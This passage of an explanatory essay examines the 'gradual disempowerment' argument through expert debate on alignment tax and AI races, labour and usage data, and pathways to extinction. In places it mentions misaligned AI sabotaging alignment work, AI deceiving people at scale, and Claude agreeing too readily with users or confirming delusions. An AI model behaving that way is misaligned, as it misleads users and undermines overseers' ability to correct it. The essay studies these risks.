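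Davidson found this more convincing than he expected but still thought it unlikely. AI has to be accurate where customers can check its answers, and this honesty may carry over to other subjects. A company's own staff also have strong reasons to want a truthful version for internal use. These are good reasons to expect some people would receive warnings, but they don't show that enough people would act on them.

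Climate change came up in the debate as an example of advice that people don't fully act on. Scientists have issued detailed warnings for decades, and one commenter argued that the response is still far too small. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher who doubted that everyone would lose power, thought this overstated how pessimistic the scientific reports are. Governments have cut some emissions, but slowly and unevenly. Greenblatt had already made an exception for problems that require coordination, and his case for AI advisers is strongest where one person or company can act on the advice alone.

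### Krueger's two teams

Krueger used a simple model to explain why good intentions could fail under competition. Two teams, A and B, each consist of people and AI, and the people start out in charge of both. Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B asks for the same thing, on the condition that its people are sure to stay in charge. The team with more power at the end of the week survives. Krueger predicted that team A would survive, but that its people would no longer be in charge.

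His prediction depends on how much power team B loses by imposing its condition. The loss is enormous if people have to understand and approve everything the AI does. Greenblatt replied that they could let the AI gain power exactly as team A's AI does, and keep only the final say over how to use the resources. Similarly, a family can let a manager make all its investment decisions and still decide how to spend the money. The AI would also have to keep the people alive, which Greenblatt expects to take few of its resources once AI is very powerful. Team B would then lose almost no power, and would win nearly half the time even if only one team could survive.

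He also questioned whether only one team would survive. A slightly less efficient company usually has a smaller market share than its rival and may stay in business for decades.

Greenblatt's reply works if team B has solved alignment, because the AI must hand over the resources when asked, perhaps after years in which nobody on the team could follow what it was doing. He therefore also considered what would happen if neither team had solved it.

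In that version, team B stops for a month to work on the problem, and this gives it a 50% chance of success. Before the delay, team B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind team A to three months ahead. To win after losing a month, it must have been more than one month ahead, which covers two of the six months in the range. Its chance of winning with its people in charge is therefore:

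2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

That is a third of the 1/2 it would have had if alignment had cost nothing.

The result depends on how close the race is. Suppose, for illustration, that each month of work halves the remaining chance of failure. The table gives team B's chance of winning with its people in charge, both in Greenblatt's race and in one where either team could be up to a year ahead.

| Delay for work on alignment | Leads of up to 3 months | Leads of up to 12 months |
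|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 17% | 23% |
| 2 months | 13% | 31% |
| 3 months | 0% | 33% |
| 6 months | 0% | 25% |

In the close race, team B can spend only about a month working, and its chance never rises much above one in six. With larger leads, it can work for three months and double that chance.

Greenblatt doesn't think this failure is gradual disempowerment. Team B fails because it hasn't aligned its AI in time, and because the people on team A don't care whether they stay in charge. The second condition is odd, since most founders and presidents care a great deal about staying in charge. If the people on team A did, they would also have a reason to slow down, and the two teams could try to reach an agreement.

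### Paying once or paying forever

Greenblatt identified a more important disagreement with Krueger, about how long the "alignment tax" lasts. This tax is the speed, money or power that an actor gives up to keep its AI safe and under human control. Greenblatt thinks that a careful team would mostly face it once, after which its AI would help keep later systems aligned. He took Krueger to expect the tax to continue indefinitely.

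Suppose two teams start with equal power, but only the careful one bears the tax. The table gives the careful team's power as a percentage of its rival's.

| Time | One loss of 30% | Loss of 1% every week | Weekly loss that starts at 1% and shrinks by 5% each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 70% | 59% | 83% |
| 2 years | 70% | 35% | 82% |
| 5 years | 70% | 7% | 82% |

A large one-time loss leaves the careful team weaker but still important. A loss of 1% a week seems trivial at first, but after two years the team has about 35% of its rival's power. The last column shows that the loss doesn't have to end at once, as long as better methods keep reducing it.

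Krueger's best reason to expect a lasting tax is that he thinks strong evidence of alignment will remain very expensive to get. Developers can't responsibly rely on a new system without that evidence, even if the system is perfectly aligned. He therefore expects a company that releases its AI because it seems fine to stay ahead of one that makes sure first.

Research on verification partly supports him. Großmann cites a proof by Agarwal that no finite number of tests can in general certify an AI's alignment across an unlimited range of situations. For some types of AI, no procedure can determine whether the AI is aligned. Großmann also points out that very reliable systems can fail often if people use them enough. An AI that fails once in a million uses will fail about a thousand times in a billion uses.

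These proofs are about worst-case guarantees, as Großmann acknowledges. People rely on surgeons and bridges without such guarantees, and a company could likewise rely on its AI if it had good evidence about it. The proofs make a one-time certificate implausible, but they don't show that continued checking would be burdensome enough to decide a race.

Krueger also described how an honest, obedient AI could lead its owner to lose control. The AI tells its owner that it can build a successor that will beat the competition but has only a 90% chance of being aligned, and the owner agrees to go ahead. If owners accept these odds seven times in a row, and each risk is independent, the chance that every successor is aligned falls to about 48%.

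Davidson thinks this half-aligned period would be short. Developers could put millions of AI systems to work on alignment, thinking more than a hundred times as fast as people. If these systems were reasonably well aligned, each generation would make the next better aligned. If they were badly misaligned, they might sabotage the work, which is the older danger of power-seeking AI. He concedes that alignment might get harder as AI becomes more capable, or that competition might leave too few resources for it. In either case, the alignment tax could last long enough for the competition Krueger describes to matter.

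### Obedience and the power of a few

Solving alignment could even remove a safeguard for most people, because soldiers and officials can refuse orders and an AI that obeys its owner perfectly will not. If only a few people own the most capable systems, better alignment gives them more power over everyone else.

Greenblatt argued that a few humans could keep control and cheaply support the rest, but added that an ordinary person should not find this reassuring. Davidson accepts that states may lose their reasons to serve citizens once they no longer need citizens' work, and that power could collect in the hands of capital owners, executives and officials. Unlike a coup, this could happen without anyone planning it, if leaders let markets and political competition take their course.

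Aligned AI could limit disempowerment if everyone had it. Davidson suggested that each citizen could have an AI that actively represented their political interests. It could read every bill, explain how the bill would affect them and help them organise. But citizens would still need some leverage for the AI to use, such as votes that count or property rights that others respect, just as a tenant with an excellent lawyer still needs a law that protects tenants.

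There is therefore a serious possibility that most people would lose influence even if AI did what it was told. This would require machines to replace nearly all human work, ownership to stay concentrated, and governments to stop correcting the result. The last condition is much less certain than the other two.

### Whether the powerful would lose control too

After a couple of days of thinking about the paper, Davidson made a rough guess that total disempowerment with alignment solved was about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. That could still be a substantial risk, since a tenth of a 20% chance of extreme power concentration is 2%. One of the paper's co-authors objected that a danger doesn't have to be as likely as the others to deserve attention, and Davidson then qualified his claim.

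Another participant in the debate estimated about a 40% chance of something like gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration and the loss of democracy. This estimate can't settle the disagreement because it combines the two outcomes that Davidson wanted to separate.

Davidson mainly argues that only a few dozen people would control the leading companies and countries. They would want to keep their power, and truthful AI could warn them if they were about to lose it. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because each side can punish cheating later. In the worst case, he suggested, they could shelter in bunkers while their AI systems competed, then take control of whatever those systems had won.

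Repeated dealings help only while neither side can win for good. Suppose that two leaders each gain 3 a year from cooperating and 1 a year from racing, and value each year at 90% of the year before. Cooperation is then worth 30 in total and racing 10. One leader considers breaking the agreement to win outright, which would be worth 5 a year, or 50 in total. If the attempt fails, both sides race from then on. With a chance q of success, breaking the agreement is worth:

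50q + 10(1 − q)

This is more than 30 whenever q is above one half. An agreement between two leaders with similar power could therefore hold for years and then collapse when one of them makes a breakthrough.

It may also be hard to confirm that the other side is keeping its promises. Davidson noted that one country's AI would have to inspect another's training data and code to be sure that nothing was hidden. But the second country might refuse for fear that the inspecting AI would pass on its secrets.

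The co-author who criticised Davidson's post thought that leaders might also give up their power knowingly. A ruler could agree to be rich and powerful for the next hundred years and then let their AI take over their domain and do as it pleases. If enough rivals accept such bargains, those who care about the distant future may have to do the same to survive the next few years.

Davidson replied that this story involves misalignment, because a ruler with aligned AI could hand the domain to a system that represented their interests. The co-author disagreed, arguing that circumstances can force people to choose between power now and control later, even if every AI is obedient. But he admitted that his main worry was a large alignment tax, which would lead people to use unsafe AI even though a safe version existed.

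Paul Christiano, who gave the narrow definition of alignment, argued that such short-sightedness would lose people only a limited amount of influence, because people with aligned AI can copy most of the strategies that an unaligned AI would use to gain it. Those who care less about the future will lose some of their share of influence over it, but the others can keep theirs. Suppose that unaligned AI has 1% of the world's resources and uses all of them to gain influence over the future, while people have 99% and use a tenth of theirs this way. The AI ends up with about 9% of the influence, nine times its original share, and people have the other 91%.

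Roger asked for a concrete story in which power ends up with AI systems pursuing aims that no human supports, rather than with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians. He noted that most shareholders already know little about what their companies do, yet the companies still pay them. He thought it unlikely that everyone would lose control as long as AI systems did not deceive or sabotage people on a large scale, had no strong property rights and did not take part in a global war. One co-author mostly agreed about these conditions, but could imagine serious disempowerment without any of them failing completely, and expected the limit on AI rights to weaken first.

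If AI systems gained property rights, they could keep wealth that no person had a claim to, and Greenblatt's argument about who spends the profits would no longer apply. But granting those rights would be a political choice, and aligned AI advisers could warn against it. Everyone could also lose control if the alignment tax stayed high for years, or if leaders kept giving up future control for present power. Each of these is possible, but the debate has produced no good evidence that any is likely once AI reliably does what it is told. Kulveit and colleagues are right that alignment alone is not enough, but they have not shown that the people who control aligned AI would lose power along with everyone else.

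## What labour data, usage studies and expert assessments show so far

Since Kulveit and colleagues published their argument in January 2025, economists have tracked which workers are faring worse, and other researchers have studied what people delegate to chatbots. Most of this evidence bears on the early steps of the argument, in which AI takes over work and employers need people less. Whether the owners of AI would keep their power is harder to study, because that question concerns a future in which machines do nearly all the work.

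### A record low for the US labour share

American workers received 52.8% of the output of nonfarm businesses in the second quarter of 2026, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. That is the lowest share since the series began in 1947, down from 63.9% in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*.

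A broader official measure is also at a low. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income from everything the country produces, in the third quarter. 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The two percentages differ partly because the BLS adds an estimate for self-employed people's work. Subtracting either one from the 60% that Kulveit and colleagues quoted would be a mistake, because that figure may use yet another definition.

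A falling labour share is the first prediction of the gradual disempowerment paper's economic argument, but most of the fall came before today's AI. The BLS measure averaged 62.4% in the 1980s and 55.5% from the start of 2020, according to Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global. Scheid attributes the latest drop partly to AI. GDN Online puts more weight on weaker unions, factories moving abroad and earlier automation, and mentions AI only as a possible cause.

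The labour share has fallen faster recently. In the BLS series *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), it dropped 1.8% in the year to the second quarter, from about 53.8% to 52.8%. One percentage point a year is more than twice the average pace since 2000. But the yearly drop was only 0.7% at the end of 2025 and 1.6% in the third quarter of 2026, so the rate varies. Even if the share fell by a point a year, workers would still receive over 40% in 2036. The collapse in Korinek and Suh's simulations would require a much faster decline than any seen so far.

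### Young workers in exposed jobs

If AI were replacing people, the effect should be strongest in the jobs it can do best. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tested this with monthly records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time American workers. They divided occupations into fifths by how much of the work a language model could help with or take over. The table shows how employment changed between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026.

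| Group | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| All workers | +6% |
| All workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Ages 35 to 40, all occupations | +11% |
| Ages 22 to 25, all occupations | −2% |
| Ages 22 to 25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Ages 22 to 25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |

Among the youngest workers, employment in jobs exposed to AI has fallen to 89% of its old level, while employment in other jobs has risen to 110%. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of economy-wide job losses.

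The gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, and less because of dismissals. The declines were in occupations where people use AI to do a task outright. Where they use it more as a helper, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced staff. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suggest that AI handles written knowledge well, which is most of what a new graduate offers, but is worse with knowledge gained through years of practice.

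The summary *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) does not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It reports that the gap shrinks after accounting for education and is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Some of the divergence also predates generative AI. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which weakens the most popular alternative explanation, that higher rates caused it.

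Other studies give mixed results. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found young workers in exposed jobs falling behind in the Current Population Survey, a national household survey. But the number of young workers in those jobs had barely changed, so the gap came mainly from growth elsewhere. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews two less alarming results. Chandar, one of the *Canaries* team, looked at workers of all ages in the same survey and found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations. Iscenko and Millet found that advertisements for junior and senior posts in highly exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022. The decline began months before ChatGPT was released, so something other than chatbots must have started it.

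The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy cites a 2026 working paper in which eight in ten senior executives said AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their organisations.

The shortage of entry-level jobs fits particularly well with one of the four pressures in the economic argument, the decline in spending on human skills, because firms that hire fewer trainees now will have fewer experienced people later. But a 19% gap that has lasted a few years is too small and too recent to show whether that spending is declining.

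### From doing the work to watching it

Job counts don't capture changes in what people do at work. MIT's *Humans in the Loop* (2026) studied more than twenty companies in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing that had tried generative AI. Where companies used it, they increasingly asked professional and technical staff to oversee work those staff used to do themselves. Some of these jobs resemble an airline pilot's, with interesting problems and good pay, while others consist of reading AI output all day.

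The companies used AI to do routine tasks, to help novices work as if they had more experience, and to predict what specialists would say. The last use is most relevant to the disempowerment argument. A product manager who asks an AI what the legal department would think has less reason to call a lawyer, so the company depends on its lawyers a little less, even though nobody has lost a job.

Supervision is a form of explicit control, and it works only if the supervisor can recognise a mistake. Armstrong and Shah (2026), who wrote up the study, warn that people who do a task with AI may not retain knowledge of it, and may be tempted to pass on impressive work that they don't understand. Their proposed remedies include planting errors and rewarding staff who catch them. In an August 2026 paper described in EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026), Mitchell,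 Ghosh and Passi say that a person who has to approve an AI agent's actions repeatedly may stop paying attention. Kulveit worries about officials who approve whatever AI proposes, and these findings suggest how ordinary staff could come to do the same.

The study also contains evidence against the argument. Companies varied widely in how they used the technology, and employees had considerable freedom to decide how it fitted into their work. If competition already determined how much companies automated, those in the same industry should have used the technology in more similar ways. The pressure to automate may grow as AI improves, since human checks cost a company little only while the AI's work still needs checking.

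### What people hand over to a chatbot

The most detailed evidence on delegation outside work comes from *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude on Anthropic's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025. Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain of Anthropic wrote it with Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who had both co-written "Gradual Disempowerment".

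Sharma and his co-authors wanted to know whether people were losing control within their own situations. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could persuade this person that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting the economy first, or draft a letter to the council that doesn't express what they think.

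A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly rated a conversation's potential to have one of these effects as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| What could go wrong | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI supports a questionable belief | The AI confirms a delusion or supplies invented information |
| Delegated value judgements | The user regularly asks the AI to rule on right and wrong | The user relies on the AI for moral judgement as a matter of course |
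| Delegated actions | The user regularly hands over significant but isolated decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

One Claude model removed conversations that had little to do with the subject, such as purely technical work, and a more capable one rated the rest on a four-level scale. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a loose test, because a rating of "moderate" passes even if the human chose "severe".

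Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, for example somebody in an acute crisis. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 conversations a day.

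About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use. In some conversations, people repeatedly asked for romantic messages, and Claude supplied the exact words, the emojis and the number of hours to wait before sending them. When the problem concerned users' beliefs, Claude mostly agreed too readily with what they already thought and seldom made things up.

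The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In another 0.018%, users had taken an action that did not seem to be their own, such as sending a message Claude wrote and immediately regretting it, with "it wasn't me" a typical comment. These rates are probably too low, because a person who regrets taking advice may never tell the chatbot.

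In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, but above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

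A company that trains its AI to earn good ratings could also train it to disempower people, which bears on the claim about bad incentives. Sharma and his co-authors checked for this in a preference model, a program that scores possible replies during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get Claude to take over a user's judgement and generated 32 replies to each. The replies the preference model scored highest were about as disempowering as replies picked at random. In this test, Anthropic's scoring neither worsened nor reduced the problem.

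Moderate and severe cases also became more common in the rated conversations over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had just released new models, but the researchers do not confidently attribute the rise to them. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Models also make fewer simple mistakes for users to complain about, so personal conversations could make up more of the rated sample without becoming more common overall.

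### From one person to a whole society

*Who's in Charge?* links individual cases to society-wide loss through competition from teams of people and AI. The paper also predicts that each person's small losses will compound. Someone who acts on an AI's judgements for years may end up with a job and a marriage they would not have chosen themselves.

They describe gradual disempowerment as more permanent and more structural than anything they measured, and note that it could occur with or without individual disempowerment. By their definition, a nurse who understands why a hospital replaced her and votes according to her own values is fully empowered, although she has lost her wage and her power to strike. A man who lets a chatbot write his love letters could count as disempowered, although he has lost no economic or political leverage.

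The low rate for software is also weaker evidence than it seems. An engineer who lets Claude write an entire program has delegated far more economically valuable work than the man with the love letters, but the first filter would probably remove the conversation as purely technical. The researchers don't count the loss of a skill as disempowering unless people need it to see the world accurately or act on their values. They compare other losses to forgetting how to navigate by the stars once one has satellite navigation. But the loss of skills that employers pay for is central to the economic argument.

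### Machine-written text, companions and the state

The cultural argument begins with AI producing much of what people read, and AI already helps write a substantial share of some kinds of text. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues studied the words in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts and found a sudden rise in those that chatbots use often, such as "delves". They estimated in 2025 that at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024 had been processed with a language model. Using a similar approach, Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated that the share of AI-assisted text in late 2024 was up to 24% in corporate press releases and nearly 14% in UN press releases.

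Culture also depends on what people read and repeat, not just on what is written. Graphite, a marketing firm, estimated in 2025 that AI wrote about half of new articles on the web, but that people wrote 86% of the articles in Google's search results. Most of the AI-written articles may therefore have had few readers. All of these estimates rely on statistical detection, which is less reliable when someone has edited the text by hand.

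In a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for families, 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. By contrast, Aaron Chatterji and colleagues found that only 1.9% of messages to ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, concerned relationships and personal reflection. Neither figure measures whether companions change what people believe, which is the part of the cultural argument that most needs evidence.

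Governments are adopting AI quickly from a low base. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, counted 571 uses of AI at eleven federal agencies in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. These totals count a tool that summarises emails the same as one that helps decide who gets a benefit, so they don't measure how much judgement officials have handed over to machines.

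The military evidence is more troubling but more contested. In 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said that analysts examine each target independently. If the officers' account is right, people still gave the orders but had little time to object to one. This would weaken the restraint that soldiers place on a government long before anyone builds a fully autonomous army, though it would not show that commanders had lost control.

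### How experts assess the risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is the closest thing to an official scientific assessment. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it. It splits the subject of gradual disempowerment between two categories instead of giving it a chapter. Loss of control appears under malfunctions, alongside unreliable software, and effects on jobs and human autonomy appear under "systemic risks". Like the payroll data, the report shows no visible effect on total employment but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers.

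This arrangement suits the evidence, because researchers study jobs and autonomy separately. But it has no obvious place for the fifth claim, that trouble in the economy, culture and the state would spread from one to another. The omission is unlikely to be an oversight, since the writing group included Douglas and Duvenaud as well as Tom Davidson, one of their most careful critics. The report also describes uneven adoption, with more than half of the population using AI in some countries but probably fewer than 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. This gives some support to Jedlička's doubt that disempowerment would be global.

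Researchers have surveyed experts on related questions, but not directly on gradual disempowerment. In 2022, the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked 540 technology experts whether the AI systems of 2035 would let people easily stay in control of most decisions that involve technology, and 56% said no. Pew noted that the respondents chose to take part, so the percentage doesn't represent experts in general.

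Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". That wording covers both a sudden takeover and a slow loss of influence, so the answers don't show which one respondents had in mind. Asked about more specific dangers, 73% expressed substantial or extreme concern about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and 71% about AI making economic inequality worse. Both concerns are closer to power concentration than to everyone losing power. The survey also predates the 2025 paper, so respondents had not read its argument.

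### Why the early stages look alike

Nearly all of these figures measure how far AI replaces people at particular tasks, but people can lose work without losing influence. American farmers fell from roughly 40% of workers in 1900 to under 2% today, yet they remain one of the country's most effective lobbies. English handloom weavers lost their trade in the nineteenth century and got almost nothing from Parliament. Researchers would have to track people's bargaining power and political influence after AI takes their work to tell whether displaced office workers are more like the farmers or the weavers.

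There is hardly any data on how far people are handing control to AI. In *The Agentic Economy* (2026), Gondauri and Batiashvili note that there are no global figures on the tasks firms delegate to AI or on how often people override it. *Who's in Charge?* covers one week of use of a single product, Claude, whose users may differ from those of other chatbots.

A bigger difficulty is that a harmless transition and a disastrous one could begin in the same way. In the example based on Korinek and Suh's formula, wages rise until machines can do about 70% of tasks, so for a long time an economist in that world would have good reason to think automation was helping workers. Good news about wages or total employment today is therefore weak evidence against the argument. A falling labour share and fewer jobs for beginners are only weak evidence for it, because both would also occur if AI were an ordinary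 technology that hurt some workers and then stopped.

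## How lost influence could lead to extinction or a permanently diminished future

Kulveit and colleagues call the end of the process an existential catastrophe, a term that the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced and that covers more than extinction. His *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out Earth's intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom wrote that a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years would be horrible but endurable, because humanity could recover. By the same reasoning, an empire that nobody could ever end would be an existential catastrophe, even if most people lived through it.

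Bostrom's category of "whimpers" comes close to gradual disempowerment. It covers futures in which an advanced civilisation slowly and irrevocably loses nearly everything we value. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, describes existential catastrophe as getting locked into a bad set of futures. The world could have no people, no civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form, which he calls an unrecoverable dystopia. Gradual disempowerment could end in extinction or in such a dystopia.

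Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, gives a rough idea of what would be lost. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10¹⁶ people could still live, over a million times as many as are alive today. This will be less persuasive to readers who give little weight to people not yet born, though they may still care whether their own children have a say in what happens.

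Bostrom's definition fits the 2025 paper imperfectly, because by "humanity" he means all intelligent life that began on Earth. If AIs replaced people and led rich, happy lives, his definition would not clearly count this as a catastrophe. Kulveit and his co-authors consider the loss of human influence a catastrophe, whoever gains that influence.

### Why extinction needs its own argument

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish human extinction from irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, but don't estimate probabilities. They argue that evidence for one step towards disaster doesn't support the whole path. Even an unprecedented global disaster would probably leave survivors, because people live in many places and some can adapt. An argument that humanity would go extinct therefore has to explain why nobody would intervene in time and why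 no group would survive.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) likewise treats existential risk as one kind of catastrophic risk, a category that also includes disasters that kill several million people. A famine that killed half of humanity would be catastrophic, but not existential if the survivors recovered.

In a single sentence of their summary, Kulveit and colleagues argue that disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction because it would be global and permanent, and people need substantial resources to flourish. The body of the paper and related work suggest five routes.

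| Route | What it requires |
|---|---|
| AI activity outbids people for land, energy and materials | People's income falls below the cost of necessities, they can't live off land of their own, and nobody gives them what they can't buy |
| Supply chains for human goods decay | Human customers can no longer cover producers' costs, and people can't make the goods themselves |
| An automated state turns hostile | No person can redirect the state, it has a reason to harm people, and they have nowhere to go |
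| A harmful ideology spreads without people | AI systems act on the ideology as well as repeating it, and people can't stop them |
| Industry makes the planet uninhabitable | Machines can tolerate conditions that kill people, and nobody limits their growth |

Each route must also reach the last survivors, which is often the hardest condition to meet.

### Whether people could afford to eat

In the online debate about the paper, Greenblatt estimated that feeding everyone would cost about 1% of world output, or roughly 37 cents per person a day. Enough wheat to meet one person's calorie needs costs about 17 cents a day at wholesale prices, so his figure is reasonable for a bare diet with little milling or transport.

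Other measures give higher figures. Farming, forestry and fishing account for about 4% of world output, or $1.50 per person a day, although this includes cotton, timber and coffee. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization put the cost of a healthy diet at shop prices at $4.46 a day in 2024, after adjusting for differences in local prices. Buying that diet for everyone would take about 7% of world output.

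| What people get | Share of output today | Output grows tenfold | Output and food prices both grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diet (Greenblatt's estimate) | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Everything from farms, forests and fisheries | 4% | 0.4% | 4% |
| Healthy diet at shop prices | 7% | 0.7% | 7% |

If output grows tenfold, feeding everyone becomes trivially cheap at today's food prices, and takes the same share of output as it does today if food prices also rise tenfold. For a healthy diet for everyone to take up half of world output, food prices would have to rise about seven times as much as output. A rich automated economy could therefore almost certainly afford to feed everyone.

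But people pay for food out of their own income. Suppose that output and food prices both rise tenfold, and that people's share of all income, including what they earn from capital and receive from governments, falls to 5%. They could not buy everyone a healthy diet even if they shared their money equally and spent all of it on food. A bare diet would take a fifth of their income. If output rose tenfold but food prices stayed the same, they could afford a healthy diet for everyone unless their share fell below 0.7%. Humanity as a whole would not face these shortfalls while people owned most of the machines.

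Another participant in the debate objected that enough food is a low standard. Giving everyone today's average standard of living would take all of today's output. In an economy ten times larger, that would be 10% of output at constant prices, which is affordable but much harder to overlook than 0.1%.

Food prices could rise because AI needs land and energy. A hectare of solar panels in a sunny place generates about 900 megawatt-hours a year, worth around $35,000 at $40 per megawatt-hour. A hectare of wheat yields about 3.5 tonnes, worth around $800. The panels cost far more than the seed, but a buyer who badly needed electricity could outbid a wheat farmer for almost any sunny field.

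There is currently plenty of land for producing both food and energy. Solar farms on an area equal to about 4% of the world's farmland could supply all the energy people use. But if energy use grew by 18% a year, the growth rate in Korinek and Suh's automated economy, after about 19 years the solar farms would need an area equal to all farmland. Deserts, nuclear power and better panels would delay this. The resource route is therefore hard to imagine at ordinary growth rates, but much easier to imagine at the rates full automation might produce.

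### Starving next to food

People have starved before when food was available. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen studied the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed two to three million people. He estimated that the food supply that year was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. Wartime spending had pushed up the price of rice, and farm labourers, fishermen and craftsmen earned too little to buy enough. Some historians think the shortage was worse than Sen estimated, but they generally accept that the poorest people lost the means to buy the food there was.

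The way food was distributed fits the disempowerment argument well. The authorities and large employers supplied cheap rice to workers in Calcutta whom the war effort needed. Many of those who died came from the countryside, and the government had less reason to fear losing their labour.

The comparison fails as a model of extinction, because most people in Bengal survived. Famines usually strike a minority, whom other people can afford to rescue if they choose to. AI also wouldn't compete for food directly. It would have to take the land, water or energy used to grow it, and roughly two billion people live on small farms that can supply at least some of their own food. A rising market price wouldn't force those families to sell their land, so somebody would have to tax them off it or take it.

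Sen also argued that no substantial famine has occurred in a working democracy with a free press, because a government that lets voters starve can expect to lose the next election. That protection works only if elections still decide who controls the state. If they do, a general famine in a rich automated economy is very unlikely.

### When nobody makes what people need

People could also lose goods they can almost afford. The French company Sanofi stopped making Fav-Afrique, an antivenom for the bites of several African snakes, because it could not sell the drug at a profit. The last doses expired in 2016. Snakebites kill around 100,000 people a year worldwide, but most victims are poor, so the company had little reason to continue despite their need.

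Kulveit and colleagues expect the same thing to happen to human goods in general if people account for a shrinking share of spending. Losing fertiliser would be dangerous because about half of the world's population depends on food grown with synthetic nitrogen, which machines don't need. AI could make entertainment and drugs that make people feel good cheap and abundant, while people still struggle to get necessities that require a lot of land or energy.

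A producer will keep serving a small market if its customers cover the costs, and AI should make it cheaper to produce things in small quantities. This route therefore depends on people first becoming very poor, or losing both the skills and the equipment to supply themselves. It could kill enormous numbers of people in cities, but small groups with land and simple tools would probably survive unless they also lost their land through some other route.

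### A hostile state or a hostile culture

In the most extreme political outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the state treats people as threats or inconveniences to manage. It might regard human decisions as a security risk and gradually exclude people from government. This explains how people could lose their freedom, but not why the state would kill them, since ignoring powerless people takes fewer resources and feeding them might use a tiny fraction of output.

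War provides a stronger motive for killing people. Greenblatt thinks more than half of all people could plausibly die in conflicts during the transition to advanced AI. But he doubts that even biological weapons would kill everyone unless misaligned AI also took over. A hostile state could cause extinction only if it controlled the whole world or if every other state also turned hostile.

Culture could contribute by making the end of humanity seem acceptable. In the past, an ideology that killed its followers would run out of people to spread it, but AI systems could keep spreading it without them. To cause extinction, those systems would also need control of weapons, food or power supplies, so this route depends on people having already lost control of the economy or the state.

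A gentler ideology could persuade people to stop having children. If each generation were half the size of the one before, eight billion people would shrink to fewer than 10,000 in about 20 generations, or 600 years. South Korea's recent birth rate of about 0.75 children per woman would cause an even faster decline. People would have a long time to change their minds, if they were still free to do so.

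### The production web

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023), two AI researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tell the most detailed story of an economy that destroys people's living conditions. The story begins with software that advises managers and then replaces them. Automated companies close deals faster, so they prefer to trade with one another, and companies that keep human workers fall behind. At first, life improves in almost every country. Goods get cheaper, and many people who lose their jobs receive enough money to retire.

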